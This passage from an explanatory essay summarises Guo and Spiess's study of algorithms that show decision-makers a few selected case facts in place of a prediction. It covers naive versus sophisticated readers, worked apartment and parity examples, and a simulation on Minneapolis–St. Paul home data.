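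### Showing a few facts instead of a prediction

A more radical remedy is to show people no prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that reads everything about a case and shows a person only a few facts, chosen for that case. For example, it might show a hiring manager five lines from a job application. The person can verify these facts and combine them with other knowledge. In the apartment task, such a display would also remove the inflated price that seems to have pulled people's estimates upwards.

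People must guess everything the algorithm leaves out. Guo and Spiess consider two kinds of reader. A sophisticated reader knows the algorithm's rule for choosing which facts to show and draws conclusions from the choice. If the rule is to show whatever is most surprising, this reader infers that the hidden facts are fairly ordinary. A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value and assumes the hidden facts are the ones that usually go with them.

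Seeing a true fact can make a naive reader's guesses less accurate. For example, a naive reader who learns only that apartment 12 in the invented sales table above has three bathrooms will guess that it has about 2.9 bedrooms, because most apartments with three bathrooms have three bedrooms. The table below measures the reader's error by adding the squared errors for bedrooms and bathrooms.

| What the reader sees | Guess for bedrooms | Guess for bathrooms | Squared error |
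|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.85 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| Three bathrooms | 2.88 | 3 | 3.5 |
| One bedroom | 1 | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| Both facts | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Showing either fact alone is worse than showing neither, but showing both removes the error. One of the methods that Guo and Spiess examine adds facts one at a time and stops when the next one would not help, so it would show neither of these two. They point out this weakness with a small example of their own. A rule that shows the facts furthest from their averages would avoid the problem here if it could show two.

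Designing a display for sophisticated readers is also risky. In another of Guo and Spiess's examples, one fact is either 0 or 1 and a second is either 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one fact. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out the hidden fact. A naive reader guesses the hidden fact's average and has a mean squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second fact. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, which also makes good selections much easier to compute.

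A simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, each with 44 recorded characteristics, compared several rules for choosing which characteristics to show. Choosing up to ten characteristics separately for each home cut the simulated reader's error about the home and its price by more than half. This worked better than showing the same list for every home or showing all 43 characteristics other than price.

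No people took part, and the last result depends on knowing each home's reported market value, which a real display would lack. The algorithm used that value to choose what to show, so it could include facts that led the reader towards it and hide those that led away. For a home that has not yet sold, the algorithm would have to aim at a predicted price instead. With the apartment formula, it would choose the facts that made $1.5 million look right for apartment 12.
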